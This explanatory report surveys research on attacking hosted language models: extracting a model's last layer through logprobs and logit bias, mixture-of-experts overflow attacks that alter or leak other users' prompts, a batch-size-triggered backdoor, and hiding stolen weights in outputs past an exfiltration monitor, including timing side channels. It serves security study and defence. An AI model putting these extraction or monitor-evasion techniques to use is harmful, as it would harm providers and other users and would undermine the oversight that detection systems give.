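# Itay Yona on deployment infrastructure as an attack surface for language models

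## Itay Yona, the co-authors, and how a language model is served

Itay Yona is a researcher in machine-learning security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models) who formerly worked at Google DeepMind. In 2024 Yona co-wrote three papers on attacks against language models. All three concern deployment infrastructure, the software and hardware between a trained model and its users. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models by sending queries that any customer could send. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) changed a model's answer to one user by choosing what other users sent at the same moment. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reconstructed another user's prompt.

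Together, the three papers support the claim that choices a provider makes for convenience or efficiency when serving a model can become security flaws. This claim is a synthesis of points from each paper. Carlini and colleagues end with a warning about "small design decisions", meaning two settings that had looked harmless. Yona and colleagues repeat an old lesson from computer security, that optimising for performance tends to open side channels (unintended paths by which a system reveals information). Yona does not appear to have published a talk or post that joins the three results into a general view of deployment security, so there is little basis for treating them as a research programme.

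The papers also differ widely in how close their attacks are to working on real systems. The model-stealing attack ran against OpenAI's live models, with OpenAI's permission. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona describe their attack as a proof of concept in a "toy experimental setting", and the prompt-theft attack is, according to its paper, currently infeasible against real systems.

### From prompt to answer

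Suppose a user sends the prompt "1+1=" to a hosted model through its API, the interface that lets outside users send prompts and receive outputs. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. The tokens then pass through the model's layers, where the weights (the numbers learned in training) transform them into a single list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of this list, called the hidden dimension, ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA family, far below the size of the vocabulary.

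One layer remains. The output projection matrix turns the hidden vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If g(p) is the hidden vector for a prompt p and W is the matrix, the logits are W · g(p). A function called softmax converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Take a toy model with a hidden dimension of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, and let the hidden vector for "1+1=" be (1, 2):

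| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
| "1" | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| "3" | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The most likely next token is "2". The software appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token, repeating this until the answer is complete.

The last column holds the logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, which some APIs return for the top few tokens. A logprob is the logit minus a constant (3.41 here), so the gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits. Some APIs also let the user raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias. A bias of +2 on "1" would raise its logit to 4 and make it the most likely answer, with a probability of 71 percent. Developers use the setting for ordinary purposes, such as keeping a model's output within a required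 format.

The three logits in the table are computed from only two numbers, so they cannot vary freely. Whatever the prompt, the logit of "2" will equal the sum of the other two. Carlini and colleagues used the same kind of regularity, on a much larger scale, to extract information from commercial models. In the smallest LLaMA, the matrix for this one layer has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, which is about 131 million numbers, or roughly 2 percent of the model.

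### Many users on one machine

A provider usually runs this calculation for several users at once. As Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantamination*, common serving programs such as vLLM, SGLang and DeepSpeed gather requests from different users into a batch and run it through the model in one pass. Batching saves money because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory on every pass, and one fetch can serve many requests at little extra cost. Yona and colleagues treat 32 sequences as a typical batch. Once the system has processed the prompts, each further pass usually adds one new token to every active request.

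In a dense model, where every token goes through all the weights, the calculations for different requests in a batch run in parallel without interacting. Yona and colleagues call it essentially impossible for one user's data to affect another's output in such a model, though Foerster and colleagues have since found an exception in the way some systems round numbers. This report uses "batch isolation" to mean that each user's output is unaffected by the other users' inputs in the same batch.

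Many large models use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which some layers consist of several subnetworks, the experts, and each token goes through only a few of them. For each token z, a gating function produces a weight gᵢ(z) for every expert eᵢ, and the layer's output is the weighted sum Σ gᵢ(z)eᵢ(z). Most of the weights are zero, so most of the experts don't need to run for that token. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for any one token.

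The rule that assigns tokens to experts is the routing, and it creates a new problem for the engineers. If most tokens in a batch went to the same expert, that expert would hold up the pass while the hardware for the rest did little. Engineers therefore often set an expert capacity, the largest number of tokens that one expert may process in a batch. Hayes and colleagues give the usual formula:

capacity = round(k × C × B × T / n)

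B is the number of requests in the batch, T the number of tokens in each, n the number of experts, k the number of experts per token, and C a slack factor that engineers raise to leave more room.

Suppose a batch contains two users' inputs, each two tokens long, and the layer has two experts. With one expert per token and a slack factor of 1, each expert's capacity is 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 tokens. Suppose also that the gating function scores the first expert highest for all four tokens. A common routing rule assigns tokens in batch order, so the first user's tokens fill that expert. In the simplest systems, the second user's tokens then skip the expert and continue to the next layer without its contribution, which engineers call token dropping. The expert might have processed those tokens if the first user had typed something else, so the second user's answer can depend on a stranger's input.

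Engineers already knew that dropped tokens could lower the quality of an answer. They treated this as a performance problem, to weigh against the computation and memory saved. Hayes and colleagues added the idea that someone might fill an expert on purpose.

They introduce it by comparing machine learning to early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one expensive machine at once. Sharing raised both productivity and the use of the hardware, but it required the system to control access and explicitly isolate each person's private data. They say machine learning has now reached a similar stage, because accelerators cost so much that providers have to share them among users.

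Batching is economically much like time-sharing, but it may be harder to secure. A time-sharing system can give each program its own region of memory and its own turn on the processor, whereas the requests in a batch go through the same calculation at the same time, and a limit such as expert capacity applies to all of them jointly. To isolate the requests, an engineer has to change the calculation itself or accept smaller savings from batching.

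### Yona's part in the work

According to the profile in AI Security Forum's *Speakers*, Yona has studied the security of language models at Google DeepMind and at AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, and has published neuroscience research in *Science*. The profile lists Yona's affiliation as MentaLeap and mentions a research community of more than 300 people focused on interpretability. Yona describes what seems to be the same community in a funding appeal, *Sustaining and Scaling a Grassroots Research Collective for Neural Network Interpretability*. According to the appeal, it began as a reading group and grew within three years to more than 500 members, including AI researchers, neuroscientists and security specialists. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 18 months of its activity with a $40,000 grant. Yona signs the appeal as "ex-DeepMind".

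Yona is the only person named on all three of the 2024 papers, but Yona's share in them varies considerably. The model-stealing paper (Carlini and colleagues) has fourteen authors, nine of them then at Google DeepMind, and Yona is listed eleventh. The conference's proceedings page lists only thirteen authors and omits Yona, but the paper itself and Microsoft Research's page for it both include Yona. The forum's profile credits Yona with pioneering the extraction techniques that won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, but that credit belongs to a large group, and the order of names does not single Yona out.

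The paper on overflowing experts, which appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, lists Hayes, Shumailov and Yona alphabetically as equal authors. The paper on prompt theft lists Yona first, followed by Shumailov, Hayes and Nicholas Carlini. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, so this is the paper to read for Yona's own contribution.

Carlini, Ilia Shumailov and Jamie Hayes had all made careers of finding weaknesses in machine-learning systems. Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, before Google merged it into DeepMind, and works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how models fail under deliberate attack. Shumailov worked at Google DeepMind on the overlap between machine learning, privacy and computer security. ML Anthology's *Hayes, Jamie* lists work on memorisation, privacy auditing and model extraction, the recovery of a model's parameters or behaviour through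 queries. The record supports calling Yona and these three frequent collaborators, but it doesn't establish that they formed one team. The papers show only that they shared an employer, and neither Shumailov nor Hayes co-wrote the model-stealing paper.

Some of the groundwork predates Yona's involvement. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, criticized most privacy research for studying models in isolation, when real models are deployed with filters and other components. The paper's eight authors included five people, Carlini among them, who later co-wrote the model-stealing paper. One of their examples is a privacy filter that stops a coding assistant from repeating its training data word for word. Whenever the filter blocks a passage, it confirms that the passage was in the training set. They used this to work out the cut-off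 date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, which has millions of users.

Another of their examples is closer to Yona's later work. Some services try to detect attacks by comparing queries across all accounts, since an attacker may open many. An adversary can then send a carefully chosen query, see whether the service rejects it, and infer whether somebody else has already sent something similar. This information leaks because one component pools different users' data, as expert capacity does in another part of the system.

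Yona and colleagues cite that study as earlier work on user privacy and say that the source of their own leak, the model's architecture, is new. The routing rule is part of the model's design, so expert routing is not purely a matter of infrastructure. But the rule exposes users only when a provider puts strangers' queries in the same batch, so the attack belongs with the other two.

The model-stealing paper builds on 2016 work by its last author, Florian Tramèr, and others on copying machine-learning models through their prediction APIs.

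Carlini and Shumailov have since left Google DeepMind. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, announced a move to Anthropic, initially for a year, and explained that DeepMind's leadership had made it considerably harder to get security papers approved for publication. Carlini was apparently still at Anthropic in 2026. Willison (2026), in *12 posts tagged "nicholas-carlini"*, relays a report that Carlini and two senior Anthropic staff met with the US Commerce Department. Shumailov had left by October 2025, when the notice for a Cambridge talk, *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* (2025), introduced Shumailov as head of AI Sequrity Company, a security firm. Hayes seems to have stayed, since an April 2026 paper by Foerster and colleagues, including Shumailov, still listed Hayes at Google DeepMind.

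Much of Yona's other work studies problems that would remain if one person ran the model alone on a private computer, so it falls outside the theme. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), an ICML paper, examines why models that should repeat a single word many times often drift into unrelated text. It traces this to the internal mechanism that marks the first token of a sequence. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), is about how a prompt can distort a model's internal representations and so weaken its safety training. ML Anthology's *Yona, Itay* also lists a thirteen-author privacy study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, on what assistants that fill in forms ought to disclose on a user's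 behalf, a question that arises however the provider serves the model.

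## What an API can reveal about a model's weights

A commercial provider usually keeps its model's weights secret and shows customers only the answers. Carlini and colleagues found that customers can work out the hidden dimension and most of the last layer from those answers. A slightly larger version of the earlier toy model shows why. It has a vocabulary of five tokens but still computes all five logits from a hidden vector of two numbers. For the three prompts below, the hidden vectors are (1, 2), (1, 0) and (−1, −4).

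| Token | Row of W | Logit for "1+1=" | Logit for "2+2=" | Logit for "2+3=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| "1" | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| "3" | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "4" | (2, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "5" | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Someone who saw only the three columns of logits could notice that the last one equals the column for "2+2=" minus twice the column for "1+1=". Any further prompt would also give a combination of those two columns, because every pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (1, 0), and multiplying by W preserves combinations. The rank of the table, its number of independent columns, therefore stays at 2 however many prompts the attacker tries.

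Sending n prompts gives a table Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of Q cannot exceed the hidden dimension h. It equals h if W and H both have rank h, which is very likely once the attacker has sent more than h varied prompts. The method depends on the vocabulary being larger than h, because a vocabulary smaller than h would limit the rank to the number of tokens.

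Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead computes the table's singular values, which measure how much the columns vary along each independent direction. For the toy table they are 8.28, 2.90 and 0. In a real model the values after the h-th are tiny but not zero, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between one value and the next. For five of six open models, this gave the right dimension to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because at ordinary precision the model uses only 757 directions.

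The same table also reveals most of W. Its first two columns of logits form a matrix with rows (3, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). This matrix equals W · G, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (1, 0). The attacker has the product but does not know G. For a real model, the singular value decomposition gives a cleaner version of this product, again W · G, for some unknown h-by-h matrix G.

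More queries cannot remove the uncertainty completely, because rotating W and making matching changes to the earlier layers would leave every answer the same. The attacker learns how the tokens' rows relate to one another but not the coordinates that the rest of the model uses. In the toy case, the row for "2" is the sum of the rows for "1" and "3" in both W and the stolen matrix. For the smallest LLaMA model, G would have about 17 million entries, roughly an eighth as many as W.

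### From logprobs back to logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned the top five logprobs and let users add a bias between −100 and 100 to as many as 300 tokens. Together, these two features were enough to recover the full list.

Let R be the most likely token for a prompt and i any other token, with logits z_R and z_i. The attacker adds a bias B to token i that is large enough to bring it into the top five. The API then returns two logprobs:

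y_R = z_R − S

y_i = z_i + B − S

S is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, including the biased one. The attacker doesn't know S, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first removes it:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

The paper prints the last sign as a minus, which appears to be a misprint. In the toy model, a bias of 10 on "5" for the prompt "1+1=" gives logprobs of about −6.004 for "2" and −0.004 for "5". Subtracting the second from the first gives −6, and adding the bias of 10 gives 4, the true gap between the logits 3 and −1. With a minus sign, the result would be −16.

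Each query reveals four logits, because the reference token takes the fifth place. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension, h, needs logits for slightly more than h tokens per prompt, so recovering the dimension costs much less than recovering the layer. Carlini and colleagues also saved money by giving one token such a large bias that the model kept repeating it. Each repetition lengthened the text, so it counted as a new prompt and revealed four more logits within the same request.

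Weaker versions of the attack work on stricter APIs. If the API returns only the top logprob, lowering another token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the change reveals the other token's probability. Even with no logprobs, an attacker can estimate a token's logit by adjusting its bias until the model just starts to choose that token. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five logprobs.

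### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested five models that OpenAI offered in January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

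OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights. After they fitted the best G, the stolen matrices differed from the real ones by a root-mean-square error of at most 0.0007. The paper's abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for extracting the full gpt-3.5-turbo layer, but that estimate is for the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost about four times as much.

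These are exact results on live commercial models, so the evidence that the attack worked is very strong. Its importance is less clear. The layer makes up about 2 percent of the smallest LLaMA and about 0.4 percent of the 65-billion-parameter version. There is also no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before, because the rank argument applies only to a purely linear step and the earlier layers are not linear. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer, though they thought it might help other attacks. They showed that an outsider can extract some exact weights from a production model, which most researchers, including themselves, had thought impractical.

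### Disclosure and defences

Carlini and colleagues say they had the idea in 2020 but saw a use for it only in October 2023, when they realised it would work on production APIs. They notified the affected companies that December and gave them the standard 90 days before disclosure. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

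Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers tend to choose powers of two and faulty outputs could only have raised the estimate. They inferred that the model probably used around 7 billion parameters per token. The guess is plausible, but it relies partly on design convention, and the figure that OpenAI confirmed to the other group remains unpublished.

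Finlayson and colleagues did not think providers needed to fix the problem. The set of outputs a model can produce acts as a signature that customers could use to check which model an API is serving. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has retrained the last layer or replaced the model. The same group later proposed a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), based on the particular high-dimensional ellipse that a model's logprobs lie on. There is no known practical way to forge such outputs without the weights.

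Closing the leak therefore has a cost for auditors, and most of the proposed defences have one for ordinary customers too:

- Removing logit bias stops the attack but takes a useful setting away from developers. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve only some of its uses.
- Adding noise to the logits makes every answer a little worse.
- Limiting biased queries per prompt means tracking all users together, which creates privacy risks of the kind that Debenedetti and colleagues described.
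- Adding a wider, non-linear step before the logits would remove the low rank, at the price of a very large extra layer.
- Padding the hidden vector with random numbers makes the model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions. This hides the size without removing any feature.

OpenAI and Google restricted the combination of logit bias and logprobs, which made the attack about ten times more expensive but still possible. A user on OpenAI's developer forum noticed, in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, that after March 3 a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs. The user had relied on the old behaviour to see logprobs for a chosen set of tokens and wanted a workaround. The loss of function was small and seems a reasonable trade for making the attack more expensive.

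### What APIs expose in 2026

OpenAI still documents both settings. Its reference page *Create chat completion*, which lists GPT-6 models, describes a logit bias from −100 to 100 and up to 20 logprobs per position, but notes that support varies between models, particularly reasoning models. A developer in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message rejecting logprobs for such models, while another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them after setting the reasoning effort to "none". Google, by contrast, added logprobs for Gemini models on its cloud platform, which Dong (2025) announced as a tool for developers in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A user has since reported, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, that a newer Google interface leaves them out.

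*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows that a single API call can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits, even without a logit bias. All 20 logprobs are logits minus the same constant, and each format can represent only certain values. The attacker searches for a constant that, when added back, turns all 20 logprobs into values the format can represent. By this test, GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

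An API is harder to attack when it returns only one logprob, for the token the model chose, and accepts no bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the usual arrangement among commercial providers, although OpenAI's reference page describes broader access. The paper's attack, NightVision, sends prompts made of emoji, Braille and other unusual characters, so that the model's choice of next token is close to random. It repeats each prompt until many different tokens have appeared, keeps the tokens that appeared under all the prompts, and estimates the rank of the resulting table of logprobs. It then uses the delay before the first token to estimate the number of layers and parameters.

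Across 32 open models, the estimated hidden dimension was off by 23 percent on average and exactly right in four cases. For models above 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and size were off by about 53 percent. Models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens of queries. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, those queries would cost over $200,000 and give only a rough figure, whereas the 2024 attack found an exact one for $800 or less. So the restrictions seem to have worked fairly well, although some information still leaks.

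The most precise later result, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026), needs logit bias but no logprobs. The 2024 attack recovers only the gaps between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong also recover the constant, by exploiting rounding. The spacing between the numbers a computer can store doubles at each power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one case, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another, which gives identical probabilities. A bias of 2 on the first token brings it to 32 in the first case and just below 32 in the second. A tiny extra bias on the second token is then lost to rounding in the first case but not in the second, so the model can output a different token.

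With this method Chen and Gong extracted the complete last layer of a very small model, up to the unknown G, from token choices alone. The layer had 512 rows of 64 numbers, and each prompt took about 14,300 token choices. They also recovered individual logits through three common serving programs, but only on servers they controlled and under fixed conditions. Changing the batch size shifted the scores slightly, which would make the attack harder on a busy commercial service. Providers can also easily fix the vulnerability by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

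Later work has found new ways to obtain the last layer and facts about a model's design, but none of these attacks obtains weights from any other layer.

### Other ways to lose a model

For a competitor who wants a model's abilities, distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers, is more direct than recovering its last layer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, distinguishes such imitation from the exact recovery of parameters. Imitation needs neither logprobs nor logit bias, so the defences described above do little against it. Hiding most of the scores limits how precisely an outsider can reconstruct the model's probabilities, but a student model can learn a skill without matching them closely. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) therefore treats copying skills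 as a separate question.

Distillation is also hard to spot, since each question may look like one an ordinary customer would ask. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats detection as traffic monitoring, where weak signs accumulate over many requests. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues thought that distilling a model generally cost no less than training one from scratch. Even so, a distiller gets a working model, which the last-layer attack cannot provide.

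An intruder or dishonest employee who copies the weight files gets all the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 RAND Corporation framework that ranks defences against this theft on five levels. A system at the first level can probably stop amateurs, and a system at the second can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. The third level covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth should stop most standard operations by the most capable cyber institutions, and the fifth could plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

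Rinberg and colleagues want to help providers move from the third level to the fourth. They consider an attacker who already controls the server that runs the model but has to get the weights, a very large file, past the provider's network controls. The provider can't block all outgoing traffic because customers need their answers, so the attacker can hide the weights inside normal-looking answers, choosing each word to encode a few bits for an accomplice who poses as a customer.

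Their detector checks whether a model's tokens are consistent with the seed, the starting number the software uses to generate the model's random choices. A trusted copy of the model with the same prompt and seed should pick almost the same tokens. The provider logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate server checks a random sample. The server can check a whole answer in one pass through the model, which is much more efficient than writing the answer token by token. If a token is very unlikely given the seed, the system flags it.

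Rounding differences between runs leave some uncertainty about which token an honest model would produce, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide the message within that uncertainty. In tests, only about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain in this way. A free choice among 100,000 tokens can carry almost 17 bits, while a choice between two tokens at one position in fifty carries an average of 0.02 bits per token. This calculation makes the detector look better than it is, because an attacker might find prompts that produce more uncertainty, and the detector sometimes rates tokens from an honest model as highly suspicious.

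The measured effect is smaller. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the detector cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, a slowdown of more than 200 times. For a one-terabyte model, the estimated time for a theft rises from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the model may have lost much of its value. The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as 10⁻², but a later passage gives it as 10⁻² percent. Honest output might therefore trigger an alarm one time in 100 or one time in 10,000, a difference that matters to anyone who has to review the alarms.

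The guarantee also holds only if the attacker doesn't control the logs or the checking server, and if there are no side channels. The last assumption is hard to meet, because a compromised server could send correct answers and encode the weights in the delays between them. A check of the tokens alone would not detect this.

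## How one user's request can alter or expose another's

Stolen weights harm the provider. Expert routing can also harm other customers, because an expert with limited room processes some users' tokens at the expense of others'. Hayes and colleagues tested this on Mixtral-8×7B, which has eight experts in each layer and sends each token to two of them. Their batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens, or 96 tokens in all. An even spread would give each expert 24 tokens, and a slack factor of 1.6 raises the limit to 38:

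capacity = round(2 × 1.6 × 8 × 12 / 8) = 38

The victim's prompt, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", came last in a batch of eight, and the attacker controlled the other seven prompts. The software assigned tokens to experts in batch order, handling all first choices before any second choices, and dropped tokens whose expert was full.

The attacker began with random tokens. One expert was exactly full, with 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. The model gave "2" a probability of 25.9 percent and "1" about 20 percent. Both are low because this version of Mixtral had not been trained to follow instructions. The attacker then replaced up to 35 tokens at random, kept the change if it narrowed the gap between "2" and the next most likely answer, and repeated the process. By the 60th round the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, pushing out the victim's token. This also changed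 the routing in later layers, and "1" became the most likely answer.

The attack therefore changed the model's answer to one short prompt, where the model was already close to answering differently. The search relied on the model's probabilities for the victim's prompt, so a real attacker would have to see those probabilities, or already know the prompt and work out the attack on a copy of the model. The attack failed against the released version of Mixtral because Mixtral sets no capacity limit by default. Hayes and colleagues added the limit themselves, and they say that a limit this small would almost certainly harm answers to longer prompts.

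The attack worked with slack factors of 0.8 and 1.6 and failed at 2, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. At 4, every expert has room for all 96 tokens, so none can overflow. The failures at 2 to 3.2 are weaker evidence of safety, because they come from one prompt and a random search that Hayes and colleagues consider extremely inefficient. Engineers consider values in the range where the attack worked. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares factors from 1.0 to 1.5 for the Mellum2 language model and reports no meaningful difference in quality.

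The position of the victim's prompt in the batch also mattered, since the search failed to change the answer when that prompt came first. Even the first prompt isn't completely safe, because other users' first choices may fill its second-choice experts before its own second choices are assigned.

An attacker would find it easier to disrupt a whole kind of task than to wait for one known prompt. Hayes and colleagues tried the finished attack on two other sums. It changed the answer to one and lowered the probability of the right answer to the other by 1.5 percentage points, results they call anecdotal. In another test, with a capacity of 20 and access to the model's internals, they tried to keep the victim's tokens out of one chosen expert. That expert had been processing six of the victim's 12 tokens, and within 28 rounds it processed none.

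Overflow has much stronger effects when the attacker also builds the model. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, trained image classifiers to give a chosen wrong label whenever a picture contained a certain pattern. They then trained a later expert layer to cancel this behaviour, and supplied settings that lower that layer's capacity as batches grow. In small batches every token reaches the cancelling layer, so the model looks clean, but in large batches many tokens skip it and the hidden behaviour returns. The pattern triggered the chosen label 76 to 87 percent of the time in large batches and less than 9 percent in small ones, and four standard detection methods missed it. The attack targets people who download a model, so it provides little evidence about one customer attacking another, but it shows that a safety test on small batches can miss behaviour that appears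 under load.

### Reading a prompt through a tie

Yona and colleagues used competition for places to read another user's prompt. They studied Expert-Choice routing, which reverses the usual procedure. Instead of picking experts for each token, the software picks tokens for each expert, taking the K tokens in the whole batch that score highest for it. With B sequences, a maximum length of L tokens, N experts and an average of γ experts per token:

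K = B × L × γ / N

For 32 sequences, a maximum length of 40, eight experts and a γ of 1, K is 32 × 40 × 1 / 8 = 160. Every expert processes exactly 160 tokens, so no expert delays the others. A token that ranks 161st for an expert is not processed by that expert, and a token that no expert processes is dropped.

Suppose the victim's message is "hello" and the attacker has already worked out "hel". The attacker sends "hel" followed by a guess at the next letter, and fills the rest of the batch so that the guess and the victim's letter compete for an expert's last place. The model computes a token's internal representation from that token and the text before it. If the guess is "l", both letters have the same representation and therefore the same score, and the software has to break the tie. The version Yona and colleagues attacked favours whichever comes first in the batch. A wrong guess normally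 gets a different score, so the order has no effect. There are six cases:

| Score of the guess | Guess comes first in the batch | Victim's token comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the victim's token | Guess processed | Guess processed |
| Lower than the victim's token | Guess dropped | Guess dropped |
| Equal to the victim's token | Guess processed | Guess dropped |

The paper's table attributes these outcomes to the victim's token. This appears to be a mistake, since the token with the higher score should keep its place and the attack depends on what happens to the guess.

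An attacker can test a guess with two queries, one with the guess before the victim's message and one with it after. If the expert processes the guess only when it comes first, the guess is right. The attacker needs to see only the output for their own message.

But that output doesn't directly show which experts processed the guess. A token dropped in one layer changes the calculations in every later layer, and other tokens in the batch can cause changes too. The attacker therefore runs a private copy of the model, computes the output for each possible combination of experts, and looks for the closest match.

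Yona and colleagues tested the attack on only the first two layers of Mixtral, which they converted to Expert-Choice routing. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled out one character per token, and the attacker guessed from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. They also rounded the routing scores to five decimal places, because tiny arithmetic differences can otherwise break a tie. Under these conditions, the attack recovered 996 of the words in full and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters. Four of the five missed characters were in nine-letter words. This rate required trying all eight experts and six capacities.

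The results show convincingly that the leak exists in this setting. They are weaker evidence for ordinary prompts, which are longer and draw on a vocabulary more than a thousand times larger. The tie-break also depends on how the software library PyTorch sorts tied items. The version used in the experiments kept them in order on a GPU when sorting more than 32 items, but did not do so reliably on a CPU.

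### What the attack costs

For each of the M tokens in a secret, the attacker may have to try all V tokens in the vocabulary at up to M positions in the expert's list. The number of guesses grows as V × M², with two queries for each guess. Recovering a five-letter word with a vocabulary of 27 tokens takes at most 5 × 27 × 5 = 675 guesses, or 1,350 queries, though the attack averaged about 100 queries per character. Recovering a 100-token prompt with Mixtral's full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take up to 320 million guesses.

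The work on the private copy grows much faster. A token may or may not go through each of the N experts in each of the D layers, which gives 2^(D×N) combinations. With two layers of eight experts, that is 65,536. Yona and colleagues saved time by estimating the path and checking only combinations that differed from it in at most four places, which left 2,517. With 32 such layers there would be 2^256 combinations, a number with 78 digits, so the method as published can't be applied to a full-sized model.

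Checking a complete guess takes far less work. The last token's representation depends on the whole message, so an attacker who suspects a particular prompt can confirm it with two queries to the target, without searching through combinations. This could matter when a message has only a few plausible versions, such as a form letter with one sensitive field.

### How realistic the attacks are

In the prompt-theft test, the attacker has a copy of the model, decides where every message goes in the batch, and can have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside their own. Yona and colleagues call these capabilities unrealistic and say the attack is not currently feasible against real systems.

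Yona and his co-authors expect the attack to improve. A language model could propose likely next tokens, so the attacker wouldn't have to try the vocabulary in order. A binary search might find the right position faster, and sending several guesses in one batch might reduce the two queries to one. Targeting the last expert layer instead of the first might remove the need to reconstruct the token's path, which is the step that scales exponentially. They also think the attack could work without a copy of the model, though less efficiently.

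These are conjectures, and most concern computation. Yona and colleagues suggest only that future work might control the batch by exploiting timing or features of the serving software. Getting the victim's request repeated may be the hardest condition to meet, since a person usually sends a private message once. A hidden instruction that an application attaches to every request would be a more plausible target.

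No later work appears to have carried out the tie-break attack under weaker assumptions, though there has been some progress on crowding experts. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) describes prompts that send all their tokens to the same few experts, in order to overload the chips that hold them and slow the service down. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model's internals but can't choose which experts to overload, so the method wouldn't reliably hit the ones a particular victim needs. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, corrupted other users' answers while acting as ordinary API clients, but they did it through bugs in how serving programs store and reuse data.

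### Which models route this way

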